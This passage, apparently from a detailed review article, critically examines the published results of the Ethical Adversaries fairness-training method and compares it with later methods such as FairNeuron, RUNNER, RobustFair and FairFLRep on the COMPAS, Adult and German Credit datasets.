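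If the target is the COMPAS score, an accuracy of 0.794 means that the network imitates COMPAS well, and an EO near zero means that it treats people alike if COMPAS had rated them as risky. That would be a weak form of fairness, because ProPublica had criticised those ratings. Comparing this accuracy with that of models that predict reoffending would also be misleading.

The table's entry for COMPAS suggests that the evaluation mixed the two targets. It lists an accuracy of 0.655 and an EO of 0.000. ProPublica's error tables imply that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were correct for 65.1% of Black and white defendants combined, so the accuracy figure probably uses actual reoffending. But the same tables show that COMPAS identified 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which makes EO about 0.20. EO would be exactly zero if the COMPAS score served as the true outcome, because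 the score would be compared with itself.

An accuracy of 0.794 for predicting reoffending looks implausibly high compared with other work on the same people. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, a standard logistic regression with no fairness constraint reached 0.668. Delobelle and colleagues noticed a similar gap between their own accuracy on COMPAS and the much higher accuracy Adel and colleagues had reported, which they could match only by predicting who was *high-risk*.

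The code should show which target the evaluation used. The README in Delobelle and colleagues' public repository lists separate versions of the data for the score from 1 to 10, the risk category and the actual outcome. One script for early experiments reads the version with the score. This is consistent with training on the score, but it does not establish which target was used to calculate the published accuracy and EO.

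### How much depends on the settings

Delobelle and colleagues also varied the adversarial fraction, the number of altered examples as a share of the original training set. On COMPAS, they added 50 examples per cycle and measured the network each time. Utility peaked at a fraction of 25% and then declined, while DPR fluctuated. They suggest that a few altered examples help training balance its two goals, and that adding more only introduces noise. They used 25% in all further experiments, including those on the other two datasets.

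This design does not separate the effect of the altered examples from that of further training, because each cycle adds both. A control that went through the same cycles without new examples would have separated the two effects. The example command on the code page produces 500 altered examples, which would make up about 12% of the training set, half the recommended fraction.

Delobelle and colleagues ran all 30 random trials in the 2021 article on COMPAS, drawing λ from between 0.1 and 200 and choosing among four batch sizes. They then plotted the expected maximum validation accuracy, which is the best accuracy someone could expect after trying a given number of random settings. For example, if one setting in ten gives an accuracy of 80% and the rest give 60%, a single try yields 62% on average. Ten tries have a 65% chance of including an 80% setting, so the expected best accuracy is about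 73%.

By this measure, the full method did better than GRL, and with enough trials it also overtook the plain network. Delobelle and colleagues suggest that the extra training examples help. They also acknowledge that the results depended strongly on the settings, as the wide confidence interval shows. The measure covers only the accuracy of the best trial, so it does not show how fair a typical model would be.

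"Ethical Adversaries" examined fairness with a Pareto front, the set of trials that no other trial beats on both accuracy and DP. Many trials with λ above 50 did poorly on both. This is surprising because Raff and Sylvester had found that any λ from 50 to 2,000 worked about equally well for gradient reversal. The experiment on the adversarial fraction used λ = 100, which is in the range where the method often fails.

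The most important missing comparison is with a network trained with the Feeder but without the Reader. The table shows that adding the Feeder to gradient reversal helps, at least on COMPAS and in accuracy on Adult, but not whether the Reader contributes anything. GRL has lower accuracy than the plain network on both datasets, so the Feeder might work as well or better alone, in which case the method would not need two adversaries.

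### Whether the results would generalise

Three datasets would be a narrow basis for general claims even if the figures were consistent. All three remain popular. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30, more than any other dataset. Researchers keep using them partly because they need to compare new methods with old ones. Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts several of their objections to the dataset but still reports results on it, as a purely technical comparison with earlier work.

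In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They assembled 44 datasets, with 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, and trained 5,440 models using seven fairness methods and a baseline. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably across combinations. In many cases, the methods changed fairness and performance by no more than 0.01. Adversarial debiasing, the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, tended to rank well but often lost a lot of predictive performance in exchange for fairness. The study did not include Ethical Adversaries, but its results suggest that success on COMPAS would be weak evidence of how the method performs on other datasets.

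## Later tests and competing methods, 2021 to 2026

In *FairNeuron* (2022), Gao, Zhai and colleagues treated Ethical Adversaries as the state of the art and proposed a method that uses neither adversary. They reported better fairness, higher accuracy and much shorter training times. Their comparison is the main outside evidence on Ethical Adversaries, but it is only partly a replication, and FairNeuron performed much worse in a later re-test.

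### A rival without adversaries

Gao and colleagues start from the observation that, for some neurons, the change that would improve accuracy is the opposite of the one that would improve fairness. FairNeuron tries to find these neurons in a network that has already been through training:

1. It records each neuron's average activation over the training data.
2. For each training example, it traces the prediction back from the output. At each neuron it keeps the largest incoming contributions until they add up to a set share, γ, of that neuron's value. The connections it keeps form the example's path.
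3. It counts how many examples use each path and flags the examples on rare ones. Suppose 40 examples use four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 examples on them. If the cut-off θ is 0.3 of the largest count, the threshold is 7.5, and the method flags the five examples on the last two paths.
4. It retrains the network, with dropout for the flagged examples only. Dropout silences randomly chosen neurons, so the network cannot rely on just a few features.

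None of these steps uses the protected attribute. Gao and colleagues assume that a rare path shows reliance on race or gender, because a network that relied on such features for most people would be inaccurate. But a rare path could just as well belong to someone with an unusual profile. The method accounts for fairness only when the user tunes γ and θ. The Feeder has a similar gap because its attacks do not use the protected attribute either.

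Gao and colleagues ran a control, of a kind missing for the Feeder, in which they applied dropout to the same number of randomly chosen examples. On COMPAS, accuracy was 0.749 and DP was 0.325 with the random examples, compared with 0.799 and 0.013 with the examples that FairNeuron chose.

### How far the comparison is a replication

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | DP | DPR | EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
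| Adult, plain | 0.839 | 0.079 | 0.609 | 0.102 |
| Adult, Ethical Adversaries | 0.814 | 0.031 | 0.784 | 0.179 |
| Adult, FairNeuron | 0.832 | 0.020 | 0.869 | 0.031 |
| German Credit, plain | 0.734 | 0.048 | 0.407 | 0.142 |
| German Credit, Ethical Adversaries | 0.715 | 0.041 | 2.442 | 0.031 |
| German Credit, FairNeuron | 0.744 | 0.047 | 0.834 | 0.112 |
| COMPAS, plain | 0.621 | 0.341 | 1.860 | 0.095 |
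| COMPAS, Ethical Adversaries | 0.759 | 0.095 | 1.203 | 0.095 |
| COMPAS, FairNeuron | 0.799 | 0.013 | 1.021 | 0.058 |

FairNeuron does better than Ethical Adversaries on every measure on Adult and COMPAS. On German Credit, Ethical Adversaries has the lower DP and EO, but it reversed the disparity without shrinking it, since its DPR of 2.442 is as far from parity in one direction as 0.41 is in the other. Gao and colleagues attribute FairNeuron's weak results there to the dataset's small size. They also say that FairNeuron doubles the fairness improvement of Ethical Adversaries, but in their own table FairNeuron cuts DP by 58% on average and Ethical Adversaries cuts it by 49%.

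Gao and colleagues report running the training ten times, but their Adult row for Ethical Adversaries matches the 2021 article to the third decimal on all four measures, so they probably copied it. Their COMPAS and German Credit rows differ from the published ones, which suggests new runs. The German Credit results cannot be compared with the original because Gao and colleagues used 600 records with gender as the protected attribute, whereas Delobelle and colleagues used 1,000 records with age as the protected attribute.

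The table in *FairNeuron* also includes a second adversarial baseline, FAD, which Gao and colleagues attribute to Adel and colleagues. FAD's figures match those of the 2021 article's GRL model on all three datasets, except that its DPR on Adult is 0.518, the reciprocal of the GRL model's 1.931. These figures, too, were probably copied, and those for German Credit come from a different version of the task.

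That leaves the COMPAS results as the most useful new evidence. Unlike the earlier published figures for Ethical Adversaries on COMPAS, they are consistent with each other. They imply that the model makes positive predictions for 47% of one group and 56% of the other, which is compatible with an accuracy of 0.759. The results support a weaker version of the original claim. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points and DP falls by almost three quarters, but EO stays at 0.095, whereas Delobelle and colleagues reported a fall from 0.449 to 0.008.

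Even this improvement depends on a doubtful baseline. The plain network's four COMPAS figures are the same as those Gao and colleagues give elsewhere for a network trained with dropout on every example. Their figures for ordinary training are much worse, with an accuracy of 0.575 and a DP of 0.733. They also say their COMPAS network outputs recidivism scores, so its accuracy may measure how well it imitates COMPAS. The same doubt applies to the 2021 results.

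### The re-test of FairNeuron

Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER*, a paper presented at a software engineering conference in 2024, discuss Ethical Adversaries but did not run it. They reasoned that Gao and colleagues had already covered it, and chose another adversarial method that they considered more stable and more widely applicable. They did run FairNeuron, with these results:

| Model | Adult, accuracy | Adult, DP | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, DP |
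|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.850 | 0.170 ± 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.174 ± 0.009 |
| FairNeuron | 0.857 | 0.171 ± 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.190 ± 0.008 |
| Adversarial | 0.823 | 0.066 ± 0.011 | 0.653 | 0.125 ± 0.074 |
| RUNNER | 0.838 | 0.048 ± 0.012 | 0.649 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |

FairNeuron left DP unchanged on Adult and slightly increased it on COMPAS. It raised accuracy on COMPAS by 0.3 points, compared with the 18 points Gao and colleagues had reported. The plain network's DP on Adult was 0.170, close to the 0.173 in the 2021 article and more than twice the 0.079 in *FairNeuron*.

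RUNNER uses the protected attribute directly. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the two groups' average predictions, then retrains the network with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average activations in the neurons that contribute most. This may explain why it reduces DP where FairNeuron does not. Li and colleagues also tested FairNeuron as a competitor to their own method and on a different network, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own methods. The re-test is still a good reason to doubt that FairNeuron is better than Ethical Adversaries, but it provides no new evidence for Ethical Adversaries itself.

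### Criticisms of adversarial training

Both papers object that training with adversaries is slow. Gao and colleagues measured 1,440 seconds per iteration for Ethical Adversaries on Adult, 82 on COMPAS and 33 on German Credit. A complete FairNeuron trial took 254, 44 and 31 seconds. They say in one place that FairNeuron takes a fifth of the time and in another that it takes 55%. Adding up the times for the three datasets gives the first figure, and averaging the three ratios gives the second. If "per iteration" is meant literally, both figures greatly understate the difference, because Gao and colleagues ran 50 iterations, which would take 20 hours on Adult.

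The 2021 article already acknowledged that fitting the surrogate is slow. In these measurements, Adult took 18 times as long as COMPAS, much less than the factor of about 220 implied by the theoretical complexity. The Reader probably doesn't account for most of the time. In Li and colleagues' tests on Adult, the adversarial method took 83 seconds, compared with 29 for ordinary training, while FairNeuron took more than 20 times as long as ordinary training. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the Feeder's cycle of fitting, attacking and retraining.

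The complaint about tuning is well founded, because results in Delobelle and colleagues' own random trials depended strongly on the settings. But FairNeuron also needs tuning. On German Credit, the search for γ and θ took 31.0 of the 31.5 seconds FairNeuron needed in total.

Gao and colleagues also argue that adversarial fairness training may never converge. They compare it with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates artificial data and another tries to tell them from real data. In theory, this contest is a zero-sum game with an equilibrium. Accuracy and fairness conflict only sometimes, so the game between a classifier and a fairness adversary is not zero-sum. Gao and colleagues conclude that it may have no solution. This does not follow, because games that are not zero-sum can also have equilibria. Even when an equilibrium exists, gradient training may not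 reach it.

Their evidence is that FAD raised EO on COMPAS from 0.095 to 0.114 and moved DPR on Adult further from parity. If the FAD figures come from the 2021 article, though, they should be compared with that article's plain network, which had an EO of 0.449 on COMPAS and a DPR of 0.296 on Adult. By that comparison, both measures improved. The practical worry remains because Ethical Adversaries has no automatic stopping rule.

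They also object to mode collapse, in which a GAN's generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. The Feeder alters records of real people and has no generator network, so the objection does not apply directly.

Li and colleagues add that adversarial methods are black boxes that tell developers little about why a model is unfair. This criticism only partly applies to Ethical Adversaries, because the Feeder outputs readable records. However, Delobelle and colleagues do not report testing whether a developer could use these records to diagnose a problem. RUNNER can identify particular neurons, but an ethics officer might find those even harder to interpret than a list of altered loan applicants.

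### Adversarial fairness in wider comparisons

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness methods in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, with the same data preparation throughout. Most methods have a setting that, like λ, trades accuracy for fairness, and increasing it generally had the intended effect. With adversarial debiasing, however, the results were scattered with no consistent trade-off, and changing the setting did not reliably control them, even though Han and colleagues had used gradient reversal to make training more stable. This agrees with the erratic results at high λ in the 2021 article.

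Unlike the Reader, the adversary in that method takes the model's predictions as input. Han and colleagues also tested LAFTR, which is closer to the Reader because its adversary takes a learned representation as input. They found that LAFTR's fairness was the most stable of any method during training. LAFTR also trains the representation to reconstruct the input, which may contribute to this stability. HSIC, which has no adversary and directly penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, had the best overall trade-off, but it did less well on images than on tabular data.

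*FFB* also casts doubt on German Credit as a test. With age as the protected attribute, a plain network's DP averaged 0.12 over ten data splits, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a single split could easily make a method look helpful or harmful by chance. Han and colleagues advise against using the dataset to assess fairness, but they found consistent bias in Adult and COMPAS. Their plain network's accuracy on COMPAS was 67%, so the figures near 80% in the 2021 article and *FairNeuron* seem even less likely to reflect accuracy at predicting actual reoffending.

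Other results are less discouraging. In the *RUNNER* tests, the adversarial method reduced DP on Adult fairly consistently, although on COMPAS the margin for DP was more than half the DP value. Adversarial debiasing also tended to rank well in the comparison by Simson and colleagues. Instability is a serious risk, but adversarial training often reduces group gaps.

Reducing the overall fairness gap can still leave large gaps within subgroups. Grari and colleagues trained an adversarial model for demographic parity (DP) on Adult and COMPAS, then measured DP separately in each age group. The gaps were generally smaller than in an unconstrained model, but some remained unexpectedly large, especially in age groups with few people or a very uneven mix of the two protected groups. Correcting such gaps does little to improve an objective based on averages. Their method, ROAD, gives more weight to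 people whose protected attribute the adversary can easily infer from the prediction. On three datasets, it achieved better accuracy and fairness within subgroups at the same level of overall fairness. Ethical Adversaries also uses an average objective, so it could have similar subgroup gaps despite its DP of 0.031 on Adult.

### Retraining on altered examples

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustFair*, tested an idea similar to the Feeder's, but for individual fairness, defined here as giving a person the same prediction when only their protected attributes change. RobustFair compares the model's gradients for a person and for a copy with different protected attributes, then alters the other features in ways that should make the two predictions diverge or make both wrong. It also estimates whether the true outcome would change, whereas the Feeder always keeps the original label.

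They retrained networks on RobustFair's examples and compared them with networks retrained on examples from other attacks. Averaged over four datasets, RobustFair's examples raised individual fairness from 79.3% to 89.0%, while accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.3%. With examples from four attacks aimed only at accuracy, individual fairness ended up between 77.1% and 81.9%. The Feeder's attacks also aim only at causing errors, so their examples may do little for fairness. Two existing attacks designed to expose individual unfairness did not reliably improve it either, as one raised the score to 81.8% and the other lowered it to 74.7%. RobustFair tends to generate many more examples than the other attacks, which could account for part of its advantage.

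Li and colleagues kept only examples whose similarity to the training data exceeded a threshold σ. As they raised σ, fairness first rose and then fell, with most models doing best at 0.85. Their explanation is that a higher σ lets in more examples and eventually too much noise. By their own definition, however, a higher σ should let in *fewer* examples, all closer to the training data. Fairness might instead have peaked because a low σ lets in unrealistic examples and a high σ leaves too few to learn from. Either way, the peak resembles the one Delobelle and colleagues found at an adversarial fraction of 25%, but it does not confirm that adding more examples caused the later decline.

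Individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity (DP) either. Deleting the race column achieves individual fairness but may not achieve DP. RobustFair's gains therefore do not show that retraining reduces the DP gap.

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, studied group fairness more directly. An attack on a loan model's accuracy lowers the scores of people who repaid and raises those of people who defaulted. An attack on demographic parity lowers scores in the disadvantaged group and raises them in the privileged group. Both attacks lower the scores of disadvantaged repayers and raise those of privileged defaulters, so training the model to resist one attack also helps it resist the other for these people. The attacks move everyone else's scores in opposite directions. For this second set of people, Chai and Wang derive bounds that link the model's robustness to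 its robustness for similar people in the other group, assuming that its gradients change smoothly.

Their experiments on four datasets supported this analysis. Networks trained on accuracy attacks resisted fairness attacks better than ordinary networks did, while fairness constraints without such training gave little protection. In one example with photographs of faces, a small perturbation increased the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. These experiments measure whether fairness survives an attack, whereas the Feeder is supposed to make a model fairer on unaltered data.

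*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a review of how goals for trustworthy AI conflict, cites evidence that robustness training can also do harm by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs and widening differences in performance between classes. The classes are outcomes, such as high and low income, so these differences can affect group fairness when the outcomes are unevenly distributed between groups. Conversely, fairness measures can reduce robustness by bringing training examples closer to the decision boundary, where small changes more easily cause errors. These findings concern attacks on the network itself during training, whereas the Feeder attacks a surrogate and adds a limited number of examples. They make the near doubling of EO on Adult less surprising, but they do not establish its cause.

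### Repairing networks directly

Later work on repair has moved further from retraining. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) argue that retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation and may miss the neurons responsible for unfairness. FairFLRep uses data held back from training to find the weights that contribute most to unfair predictions, then adjusts them directly. They tested it on four image datasets and four tabular ones, including Adult and COMPAS. They report that it consistently improved fairness more than existing methods, such as the earlier repair technique Arachne, while preserving accuracy and running faster. When they removed the fairness criterion from one stage at a time, they found that it mattered both for locating the weights and for changing them.
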